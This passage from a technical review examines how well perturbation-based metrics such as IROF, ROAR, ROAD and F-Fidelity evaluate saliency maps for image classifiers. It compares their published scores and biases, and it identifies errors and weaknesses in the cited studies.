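| LIME | 66.7 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Sensitivity map | 76.2 | 75.6 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.2 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 77.5 | 77.7 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
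| Guided Backprop | 80.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.5 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 78.7 | 73.5 |

Most of each IROF score does not depend on the saliency map. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores 78.5, but removing segments in random order scores 65.5. The edge detector adds 10.1 points to the random score without using the network, so the information Grad-CAM takes from the network adds the remaining 2.9. Sensitivity maps score only 0.6 points higher than the edge detector.

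The edge detector may do well because it highlights the objects, which usually have more edges than sky or walls and which the classifier probably relies on. But a flat patch of mean colour also changes a detailed segment more than a plain one, so a map of the detail in an image could score highly even if the classifier used only some of that detail.

The results for Guided Backprop support the same conclusion. Rieger and Hansen note that earlier work found its maps change little when the network's weights are randomised, so they cannot depend much on what the network has learned. Yet Guided Backprop has the highest ResNet-50 score in the table.

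It is hard to tell which of the smaller differences are real. The paper gives all standard errors as below 0.05. If this were in percentage points, scores would have to vary by less than half a point between images, which is implausible. The figure is more likely on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error could be as large as 5 points. Comparing two methods on the same images is more precise than these errors suggest, but a lead of 0.6 points over the edge detector is still weak evidence of a real difference.

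Rieger and Hansen also conclude that less accurate networks are easier to interpret, since they tend to have higher IROF scores. Grad-CAM, for example, scores 86.1 on VGG-19 and 73.5 on the more accurate Xception. But removing segments in random order also scores much higher on VGG-19, which suggests that this network loses confidence faster whatever the test removes. Grad-CAM's lead over random order is 17.7 points on VGG-19 and 23.4 on Xception, which reverses the ranking of the two networks. This lead is also an imperfect measure, because a lower random score leaves room for a larger lead.

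The IROF paper's second conclusion is that the methods keep roughly the same order on every network, with Guided Backprop and LIME as exceptions. The 2019 paper, with the same scores, says the ranking varies considerably between networks, which fits the table better. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad beat sensitivity maps and Integrated Gradients on all five networks, but Guided Backprop comes first on ResNet-50 and last on Inception, and LIME comes last on ResNet-50 and third on Xception.

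The same paper used the test to show that an average of several saliency maps is better than any single one. The average of the five gradient-based methods scored highest on four networks and tied with Guided Backprop on ResNet-50. Averaging probably removes some of the noise in the individual maps. Several of these maps also follow edges, so the average may score higher without explaining the network any better.

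The edge detector did even better on a medical task. Rieger and Hansen retrained the last layer of Xception to distinguish seven skin diseases, reaching 66.4% accuracy. SmoothGrad scored 35.3 and Grad-CAM 35.2. The edge detector scored 30.3, ahead of Integrated Gradients (29.2), sensitivity maps (25.7), LIME (23.2) and the random order (19.2).

According to the paper, the low scores imply that images of skin diseases are harder to interpret than everyday photographs. Another possible cause is that there are only seven classes. A classifier may therefore keep considerable confidence in the right class even when the whole image is hidden, which would limit the score of every map.

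### Tests against random removal

Rieger and Hansen also tested the metric itself, reasoning that a good metric should distinguish a real saliency map from a random one using few images. For each image, they removed the top 10% of segments according to the map, removed the same number at random, and compared the resulting losses with a paired t-test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the map were no better than random. They repeated the test with single pixels and with the procedure of Samek and colleagues.

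These are the results for sensitivity maps on 40 images:

| Removal procedure | t statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Segments, mean colour | 5.44 | 0.0000036 |
| Segments, black | 1.58 | 0.122 |
| Pixels, mean colour | 2.10 | 0.043 |
| Pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.062 |
| Samek and colleagues | 2.77 | 0.009 |

Segments filled with the mean colour give by far the clearest result. Two of the five p-values are above 0.05, although the text and the table's caption both describe all of them as below it. One of these two is for IROF with black segments, which did worse here than black pixels. In this table, then, using segments helps only when they are filled with the mean colour.

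An appendix repeats the comparison on ResNet-101 with 50 images. Its tables for SmoothGrad and sensitivity maps are identical to the last digit, so one is presumably a copy of the other. The Grad-CAM table supports the metric, with t statistics of 7.81 when segments are replaced with the mean colour and 4.73 when they are replaced with black. When individual pixels are replaced with black instead, t is −1.75, meaning that removing random pixels lowered the output more than removing those Grad-CAM rated highest. Chance may explain this, or the extra disturbance that scattered pixels cause.

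Even without these errors, the t-tests could not show that IROF measures what the network uses. A low p-value means only that the metric reliably separates a map from random noise. It would probably separate an edge map from noise too, since the edge detector beats the random order by 10 to 18 points on every network.

### What the segments bring in

SLIC groups pixels only by colour and position, so a single segment may contain two things that look alike but that the classifier distinguishes. Suppose that the leash in the four-region example is brown and lies across the brown dog, and that SLIC merges it with the body. For both map P and map Q, IROF then removes the head first, the merged segment second and the sky last. The losses are 0, 0.20, 0.88 and 0.88, and both maps score 0.544. IROF therefore cannot detect the only difference between the maps, which is whether they rank the leash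 or the body higher.

Averaging within segments can also hide small details. If 10 of the 167 pixels in a segment decide the prediction, a map that gives those pixels the value 1 and the others 0 gives the segment an average of 0.06. IROF would remove a segment with a uniform value of 0.1 before it. A map that correctly highlights a bird's eye or a small label can therefore score lower than a vaguer map.

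Averaging attributions over segments may favour class activation maps. One cell of a Grad-CAM map for VGG-16 covers 256 pixels, more than an average segment, so the averaging removes little detail. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) expect methods that find the right regions to do better on IROF than on deletion, and methods that find a few decisive pixels to do better on deletion.

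Their own results do not support this. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM did better than DeepSHAP on most metrics, but DeepSHAP scored much better on IROF. DeepSHAP rates individual pixels by comparing the network's activations with those for a set of reference images, so its maps are much finer. The 2020 scores are not clear either, since SmoothGrad, which also rates single pixels, comes close to Grad-CAM on most networks. Averaging may help such methods by smoothing out noise in their maps. Gevaert and colleagues used a different version of IROF, with about 100 segments, the class score before the softmax and no division. Their result may therefore not carry over to the original metric.

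Segments also only partly solve the problem they were meant to address. They group similar pixels, but with 300 segments a dog's coat still consists of many similar pieces, and removing one leaves the others. Klotz and colleagues describe an extreme case in aerial photographs, where one type of land can fill most of the picture. In one image of farmland, the classifier's confidence was still 0.98 after they removed the most relevant 10% of the pixels, and 0.64 after they removed half. A saliency map for a class that covers a large area will therefore tend to score lower than an equally faithful map for a class that covers a small area.

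It is uncertain how much the choice of segmentation algorithm affects the results. Rieger and Hansen report that SLIC and Quickshift gave similar results in preliminary experiments, but that confirming this would take a more thorough study. They preferred SLIC because it is faster. In measurements by Achanta and colleagues, SLIC took 0.36 seconds to segment a small image and Quickshift took 4.66 seconds. Quickshift also does not let the user directly set the number of segments, which would make it harder to keep the test consistent across images.

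### Later uses

IROF scores, like Average Drop scores, are not comparable across studies. *Relational Local Explanations* (Borisov and Kasneci, 2022) used ResNet-50, ImageNet and SLIC, as the 2020 experiments did. On 50 images, its random baseline scored 0.179, against 65.5% in 2020. The methods also ranked differently. LIME scored 0.421 and Integrated Gradients 0.211, whereas in 2020 LIME was barely better than random and Integrated Gradients was almost 10 points ahead of LIME.

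A score of 0.179 means that the classifier kept 82% of its confidence on average while segments disappeared in random order. This would be surprising if the test had continued until the whole image was gone, so it may have stopped earlier. LIME may have an advantage on IROF because it builds its maps by switching segments on and off. Borisov and Kasneci's method came first with 0.434, but its lead over LIME is small. The scores of individual images varied by about 0.2, which implies a standard error of about 0.03 for each average.

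Klotz and colleagues used IROF in 2025 to compare five saliency methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. The best method was a different one each time:

| Image collection | Random map | Lowest-scoring method | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigEarthNet | 0.44 | 0.48 (Occlusion) | 0.59 (DeepLIFT) |
| DeepGlobe | 0.57 | 0.65 (DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM) | 0.68 (Occlusion) |
| Five Billion Pixels | 0.39 | 0.55 (LIME) | 0.62 (Grad-CAM) |

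Occlusion is another name for the sliding window method, and DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, a simpler method that uses a single reference image. Every method beat the random map, but on DeepGlobe the best and worst methods differ by only 0.03. The formula printed in this paper gives the area under the curve, for which lower would be better, but higher scores count as better in the text and tables. Since the random maps have the lowest scores, the tables evidently contain the area over the curve.

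Klotz and colleagues also measured IROF's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric rates high if its scores stay stable when slight noise leaves the prediction unchanged, and respond when a stronger disturbance changes it. On BigEarthNet, IROF reached 0.64 with removed segments filled with the mean colour, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with random noise. Removing the least relevant segments first, with the mean colour, raised its reliability to 0.75. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to the large uniform areas in such images, where removing the most relevant segments first produces little change for many steps. The gain may therefore be smaller for photographs of single objects.

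## ROAD: filling in removed pixels so that the mask cannot be read

ROAD ("remove and debias") replaces a share of the pixels in every image of a dataset with estimates from neighbouring pixels, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. A better map gives lower accuracy when pixels are removed in MoRF order and higher accuracy in LeRF order. Rong and colleagues developed ROAD from Hooker and colleagues' ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They wanted to avoid retraining because it takes a lot of computation and because they had found that a retrained classifier can learn to recognise the class from the shape of the removed area.

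### ROAR: retraining on masked images

Masked images confuse a classifier because it has never seen any. ROAR removes the surprise by training a new classifier on them:

1. Train a classifier and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-rated 10% of pixels with the dataset's mean colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
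4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

The better the map, the further accuracy should fall.

Hooker and colleagues use artificial data to illustrate the effect of retraining. Each example has 16 inputs, and only 4 carry information about the class. The worst possible ranking removes the other 12 first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy soon falls, as if this ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy stays level until 75% of the inputs are gone.

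The same example shows a weakness of retraining. All 16 inputs share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other 4. The original model probably used them this way, in which case its loss of accuracy was partly genuine. A retrained model can find another way to subtract the noise. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class remains in the data, which can differ from what the original classifier used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the maps explain, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed inputs may have been unimportant, or other inputs may carry the same information.

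In Hooker and colleagues' experiments on photographs, two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than a random order, while ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the sensitivity maps of noisy copies of an image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. These two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-rated pixels and replacing the rest, but the methods' results then differed little.

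The full study needed 540 altered datasets and five training runs on each, or 2,700 runs in total. Smaller studies also need a lot of training. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, which required training 120 new networks. That was too many to train on ImageNet, so the comparison used the small images of CIFAR-10, where Grad-CAM was among the best methods.

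### How the shape of a mask reveals the class

Rong and colleagues give an example of the flaw in ROAR. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map marks the object, so ROAR covers it with a patch of the mean colour, which is on the same side as the object was. A new classifier trained on such pictures can learn to look for the patch and get every answer right. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

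The ROAD paper analyzes this problem using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two classes, left and right, are equally likely, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. A feature that determines the class has 1 bit of mutual information with it, and an irrelevant feature has 0 bits.

The mutual information between an image and its class limits how accurate a classifier can be. For two equally likely classes, 0 bits of mutual information allows only 50% accuracy, and 1 bit allows 100%. With half a bit, the best possible accuracy lies between 75% and 89%. Rong and colleagues can therefore use mutual information as a stand-in for the accuracy of a retrained classifier.

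Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after filling. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". The identity is

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{evaluation outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The evaluation outcome, which ROAR measures, is how much the filled image reveals about the class. Feature information, which the test should measure, is how much the pixel values add once the mask is known. Mask information is how much the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is how much the mask would still add once the filled image is known. It is large if the filling hides the mask well, and zero if the mask can be read off the image.

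In the left-or-right example, with the object covered and nothing else in the picture that depends on its position, the terms have these values in bits:

| | Conspicuous filling | Perfectly hidden filling |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigator | 0 | 1 |
| Evaluation outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The map and the mask are the same in both columns. With a conspicuous filling, the retrained classifier gets the full bit of class information from the patch. If the filling looks exactly like the background, the mitigator cancels the mask information and accuracy falls to chance, as it should when the object has been removed.

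Rong and colleagues call this effect class information leakage. It keeps accuracy high after pixels are removed, which makes good maps look bad in MoRF order, where accuracy should fall, and bad maps look good in LeRF order, where it should stay high. Suppose a map ranks the pixels so that LeRF removes the top of the picture first for one class and the bottom first for the other. The retrained classifier can tell the classes apart by the position of the hole, so the map gets a perfect score even though it contains no information about which pixels matter.

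### What a network learns from masks alone

Rong and colleagues tested how much class information real masks contain by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. Its input showed which pixels were missing from each CIFAR-10 image, but none of the pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

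A small network trained to identify the original pixels in a filled image made almost no mistakes when the fill colour was constant. The mitigator is therefore close to zero in this case and offsets almost none of the mask information.

Together the two results show that a retrained classifier could get most of its accuracy from the masks, but not how much it actually does. The paper's appendix allows a better estimate, because it gives the accuracy of networks retrained on the same masks with two different fillings. With half the pixels removed in MoRF order, accuracy was 75.0% with the mean colour and 67.5% with the less conspicuous filling that ROAD uses. ROAD computes that filling from the remaining pixels and random noise, so it neither adds nor hides information about what was in the hole. The 7.5-point difference is therefore a rough estimate of the leakage. For the SmoothGrad version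 of Guided Backprop, the difference was only 2.9 points. These gaps are much smaller than you might expect from the 80% figure, but large enough to change the order of methods with similar scores.

Leakage also occurs with text. According to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), a retraining test called Recursive ROAR leaks the correct label, which probably explains why its curves go up and down instead of falling steadily.

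### Noisy linear imputation

ROAD hides the mask by giving each missing pixel a weighted average of its eight neighbours. This works because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. A direct neighbour gets a weight of 1/6 and a diagonal neighbour 1/12, so that the eight weights add up to 1. With $d_1$ to $d_4$ for the direct neighbours and $e_1$ to $e_4$ for the diagonal ones, the estimate $v$ is

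$$v = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4}{6} + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4}{12}$$

Suppose the direct neighbours of a missing pixel have the values 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the diagonal ones have 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.6+0.6+0.4+0.4}{6} + \frac{0.6+0.6+0.2+0.2}{12} = 0.333 + 0.133 = 0.467$$

ROAD then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the final value lies between 0.367 and 0.567 about two-thirds of the time. Without the noise, a network could learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours.

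If two adjacent pixels are missing, each estimate depends on the other. Call the pixel above $p$, and suppose that one of its direct neighbours with the value 0.4, called $q$, is missing too. The seven known neighbours of $p$ contribute 0.400 to its estimate. If those of $q$ contribute 0.350, we get two equations:

$$p = 0.400 + \tfrac{1}{6}q, \qquad q = 0.350 + \tfrac{1}{6}p$$

The solution is $p = 0.471$ and $q = 0.429$. A larger hole gives one equation per missing pixel, possibly thousands. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve the system quickly.

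In a large hole, most missing pixels have only other missing pixels as neighbours, so their values ultimately come from the edge of the hole. Before ROAD adds noise, no filled pixel can be brighter than the brightest pixel on that edge or darker than the darkest. The fill is therefore a smooth blend with no texture, which may go unnoticed in a blue sky but looks like a blurred patch in a meadow or a crowd.

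### From filled images to a score

ROAD feeds the filled images to the original classifier, without retraining. For $N$ images $x_n$ with correct classes $y_n$, the accuracy after filling a share $q$ of the pixels is

$$\text{Accuracy}(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_n^{(q)}) = y_n\big]$$

where $x_n^{(q)}$ is the filled image and $\hat{y}$ is the class that the classifier gives it. Rong and colleagues calculate this for several shares between 10% and 90% in both orders and rank the saliency methods at each share.

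Because ROAD uses accuracy instead of confidence, every image counts equally, so low-confidence images cannot distort the result as they can in Average Drop and IROF. But a loss of confidence that doesn't change the predicted class has no effect. In the four-region example, suppose that the filling is neutral and that the classifier predicts "dog" whenever its confidence is above 0.5.

| Regions removed | MoRF, map P | MoRF, map Q | LeRF, map P | LeRF, map Q |
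|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right (0.70) | right (0.70) | right (0.90) | right (0.90) |
| 2 | right (0.55) | wrong (0.10) | right (0.85) | right (0.80) |
| 3 | wrong (0.02) | wrong (0.02) | right (0.70) | right (0.70) |
| 4 | wrong (0.02) | wrong (0.02) | wrong (0.02) | wrong (0.02) |

Q is better in MoRF order, as it was on AOPC. In LeRF order the two maps tie, although the model stays slightly more confident with P after two removals. For a single image, ROAD measures only when the answer becomes wrong. On a large dataset, such differences in confidence can still affect the score, because some images will be close to the threshold.

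Evaluating one saliency method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds (about 65 minutes) with ROAR. Filling the removed pixels with a constant colour, without retraining, took 18 seconds, so ROAD's imputation adds about 15 seconds.

### How well the rankings agree

Rong and colleagues tested eight saliency methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. They ranked the methods under different conditions and measured the correlation between the rankings. A negative correlation means that one ranking tends to reverse the other.

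The main results are for CIFAR-10. An appendix adds results for Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of 101 dishes, and for filling in the removed pixels with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce realistic pixels.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: MoRF and LeRF, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10: MoRF and LeRF, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
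| CIFAR-10: retrained and not, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10: retrained and not, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Food-101: MoRF and LeRF, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101: MoRF and LeRF, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Food-101: retrained and not, MoRF | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Food-101: retrained and not, LeRF | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the MoRF and LeRF rankings are unrelated when the mean colour replaces the removed pixels, but agree fairly well with noisy linear imputation. With this imputation, retraining hardly changes the order of the methods. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer necessary.

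The results for the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients fit the paper's explanation particularly well. With the mean colour and retraining, this method was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients methods in MoRF order and the best in LeRF order. Its masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy. If its masks reveal the class, accuracy stays high in both orders, which worsens its score in MoRF and improves it in LeRF. With noisy linear imputation, it came first in both orders.

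### From a retrained classifier to a frozen one

The derivation of leakage applies to retrained classifiers, which can learn that a certain mask goes with a certain class. ROAD uses the original classifier, which has not had the chance to learn this. Leakage of this kind therefore cannot explain why the two orders disagree in the second row of the table, where the images have mean-coloured holes and the network was not retrained. A more likely cause is that these images look unlike the training images. Noisy linear imputation also reduces this difference, so ROAD may work for a reason other than the one in the theory.

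The GAN results also suggest that hiding the mask is only part of the explanation. Of the three fillings, the GAN's was the hardest to tell from original pixels, yet on CIFAR-10 its MoRF and LeRF rankings agree with each other much less than those from noisy linear imputation. A GAN can add features that were not in the picture, such as new patterns on a dog's body in one example, and these may mislead the classifier even though the mask is hidden.

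How close the imputed images come to being normal inputs can be judged from the accuracies behind the rankings. These are the figures for the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, in MoRF order:

| Pixels removed | Mean colour, retrained | Mean colour, not retrained | Noisy linear, retrained | Noisy linear, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
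| 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% | 67.5% | 45.6% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% | 60.4% | 24.6% |

The imputation almost closes the gap between the original classifier and the retrained one when 10% of the pixels are missing, but the gap is still 22 percentage points when half are missing, so much of the loss ROAD measures at that stage comes from the unfamiliar images. The rankings can still agree if this affects all methods about equally. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) counts ROAD among the metrics that shift the input distribution. It describes the new pixels as zeros or noise, which doesn't fit ROAD's imputation, but the gap supports its main point.

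On Food-101, retraining still makes little difference to the ranking, with a correlation of 0.81 in both orders. But without retraining, as ROAD is used, the MoRF and LeRF rankings are unrelated (−0.03), whereas they agreed slightly (0.32) when the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour. Rong and colleagues report this decrease and note that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because the two orders may measure different qualities of a map. Still, the claim that ROAD makes the two orders consistent rests on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels.

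The small number of methods is another limitation. The results are stable when the same eight methods are run again, with standard deviations of about 0.01, but this does not show how they would change with eight other methods. For a single ranking of eight items, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to differ from zero at the usual significance level. The correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 exceed this threshold and those of 0.61 and 0.58 do not, although each correlation combines rankings at several levels of removal.

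### Large holes and blurred maps

All eight methods rate individual pixels, and their masks are mostly scattered dots, whereas masks from class activation maps remove large connected areas. Noisy linear imputation can restore an isolated pixel almost perfectly, but not a large area such as a dog's head. It also hides large holes less well, because a smooth patch stands out against a detailed background. Rong and colleagues' tests therefore provide little evidence of how well ROAD works for Grad-CAM and its successors.

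The shape of the hole matters a great deal, as Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show with two kinds of random mask. One removes single pixels all over the image and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses any information about the classifier. These are the accuracies after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
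|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Under ROAR, where lower accuracy is better, a random rectangle looks like a far better explanation than random pixels. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM did well in the 2019 comparison, and why the methods that removed whole objects did well for Hooker and colleagues. The table contains no ROAD scores, but ROAD could widen the gap, since its imputation repairs scattered pixels much better than rectangles.

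Song and colleagues base a more general criticism on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If we blur a saliency map without using the classifier, the blurred map can't contain more information about the classifier than the original. A better score therefore doesn't prove that the map has become more informative.

They prove with a small constructed case that this can go to an extreme. An image has two pixels, and only the first determines the class. The original map marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others, so it carries information about the model. A processing step then replaces every map with a fixed one that ranks the first pixel highest. ROAR now always removes the pixel that determines the class, so the score becomes as good as possible, even though the map is the same for every model. The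 score improves because the fixed map happens to pick the right pixel. The case proves that such an improvement is possible but does not show how common it is.

To test this, they applied two light filters to the maps: a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, and max-pooling, which replaces each value with the highest in a 3-by-3 square. They tested each filter on three datasets (CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers) with nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, for a total of 81 comparisons per filter. The table shows how often each filter lowered accuracy, which means a better score.

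| Test | Gaussian blur | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

Noisy linear imputation does not remove the effect. The counts do not reflect the size of the changes, some of which were small. The 81 comparisons are also not independent, because they share datasets and methods. But an improvement in almost every case is hard to attribute to chance.

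Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of the masks, which is low for smooth masks and high for scattered ones. Under ROAR, total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the level of removal. They recommend reporting total variation with the scores, and they do not advise against using ROAR or ROAD.

Blurring can make a noisy map more accurate by averaging neighbouring values, even though it adds no information, so we can't conclude that it makes maps less faithful. If a classifier relies on a dog's ear, a map that marks the whole ear may describe this better than one that marks a few scattered pixels in it. The blurring experiments can't separate this improvement from a bias towards compact holes. The random rectangles isolate the bias because they contain no information about the classifier, and they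 show that it exists under ROAR.

The filters gave inconclusive results for Grad-CAM on all three datasets. Its maps are already coarse, so a light blur hardly changes them. This bias should therefore affect a ROAD comparison of Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ less than one of Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) returns to training on masked images but avoids the leakage. It fine-tunes the classifier once on images with random parts removed. Because random masks are unrelated to the class, the network adapts to the holes without learning to infer the class from their shape. The same fine-tuned network is used for every saliency method, so the procedure needs much less computation than ROAR.

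The test also removes no more of an image than was removed during fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 200 patches, a map marks 60 as important, and the plan is to remove half of those. If fine-tuning removed at most 10% of an image, the limit is 20 patches, so the test removes a random 20 of the 60 instead of 30. It averages the result over random choices and compares it with a similar test on the patches outside the marked area.

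To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues degraded one saliency method step by step with random changes, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. They report that F-Fidelity recovers this ranking better than earlier metrics do for images, text and time series. This is a more direct check than agreement between MoRF and LeRF, because the two orders can agree on a wrong ranking. However, noisier versions of one method differ in a simpler way than Grad-CAM differs from Integrated Gradients. The fine-tuned network is also no longer exactly the one the maps explain, a problem F-Fidelity shares with ROAR.

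### Generative filling

Modern image generators can fill a hole with far more convincing content than a weighted average. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. Instead of just removing the important area, they ask the generator to paint something else there:

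1. Note the classifier's two most likely classes for the image, for instance "tabby cat" and "lynx".
2. Remove the top-rated 10% of the image in patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
3. Have Stable Diffusion fill the gap, with the name of the second class as the description.
4. Check whether the classifier's answer changes to that second class, and repeat with larger shares up to 50%.

If the answer changes to anything other than the second class, the attempt scores 0. This excludes the strange predictions that masks often cause, such as "jigsaw puzzle". If it changes to the second class, the score is a weight between 0 and 1. The same saliency method produces a map for the second class on the new image, and the weight is the share of that map's top area that lies either in the repainted part or where the method had already marked evidence for the second class.

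On convolutional networks, the older fillings (deletion, blur and mean colour) all ranked SmoothGrad first, whereas the new metric ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, first. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered masks confuse the classifier, which gives it good scores on the older metrics. Song and colleagues found the opposite bias, which favours compact masks. Both can be true, because scattered dots may confuse a frozen classifier even if a retrained one has learned to ignore them.

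The new metric also separated real maps from random ones more clearly. On VGG, the average distance between the two on a normalised scale was 0.55, against 0.42 with blur, 0.18 with deletion and 0.10 with the mean colour. On a vision transformer, blur and the mean colour did about as well as the generator. The comparison did not include noisy linear imputation, so it does not show how much a generator improves on ROAD.

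Some of the separation may come from the generator. Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly, which is why the method works with patches, and a compact area gives it more room to generate a recognisable lynx. That lynx can change the classifier's answer even if the pixels it replaced did not matter. The researchers stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds another object, but this could happen earlier on images with a lot of empty space.

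The weight has a weakness similar to that of coherency in ADCC. A method that always marks the same disc in the middle of the image would get the full weight of 1 whenever the answer changes, because its maps for the old and new images are identical.

The 22 participants in a user study mostly preferred the map that the new metric ranked first when its ranking differed from an older metric's. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but people's preferences are direct evidence only of plausibility.

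Generative filling is slow, and it works only for classes that the generator can depict. To find these, the researchers generated 20 pictures of each ImageNet class and kept the class if the classifier classified at least half of them correctly. For ResNet-50 and VGG, this left 661 of the 1,000 classes. Simpler fillings are still used. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, runs its insertion test on a background of mean colour.

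For some classifiers, a generator is unsuitable in principle for filling in removed pixels. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) examines saliency maps for networks that distinguish photographs from AI-generated pictures. Filling a hole with a diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion would add the traces that these networks detect, so the filling itself could change the classification from "photograph" to "generated".

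## What each metric rewards and penalises

Average Drop, AOPC, IROF and ROAD differ in what they hide, how they hide it and which output they measure. The table describes the original version of each metric. Later papers often change one or more of the settings it lists.

| | Average Drop | AOPC | IROF | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of test | keep | removal | removal | removal (MoRF) and keep (LeRF) |
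| Unit hidden | single pixel, dimmed by its weight | square of 9 by 9 pixels | segment of about 167 pixels | single pixel |
| Replacement value | black or mean colour | random colours | mean colour | average of neighbours plus noise |
| Output read | confidence | class score or confidence | confidence | accuracy |
| Normalisation | division by original confidence; rises count as 0 | none | division by original confidence | none |
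| What counts in the map | values | order of regions | order of segment averages | order of pixels |
| Cost of a large map | none, and often a benefit | none | none | none |
| Classifier runs per image | 2 | 101, or 1,001 with ten rounds of noise | 301 | 1 per share and order, so 18 for nine shares |

Average Drop needs by far the least computation, but it scores each image using only one masked version. The other three metrics average over many masked versions, or at least report results for several.

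Readers need to check which type of test each paper uses. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a study of networks that analyse faces, uses the name Average Drop for a removal test, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The test darkens the highlighted parts, so a high value is good, and Win % is the share of cases in which a map produces the largest drop in confidence.

### The four-region example on all four metrics

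Map P ranks the head first, then the leash, the body and the sky. Map Q puts the body before the leash. The table lists their scores and the mean confidence over the LeRF curve, which starts with the full image and removes the sky first. For P, this mean is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.70 + 0.02)/5 = 0.674.

| Map | Average Drop, two regions kept (lower is better) | AOPC (higher is better) | IROF (higher is better) | Mean confidence, LeRF (higher is better) | ROAD, MoRF, half removed (wrong is better) | ROAD, LeRF, half removed (right is better) |
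|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.6% | 0.462 | 0.513 | 0.674 | right | right |
| Q | 11.1% | 0.552 | 0.613 | 0.664 | wrong | right |

P scores better on Average Drop and the LeRF curve, and Q scores better on AOPC, IROF and ROAD in MoRF order. Because the example assumes a neutral replacement value, this disagreement comes from the classifier and not from a masking artefact.

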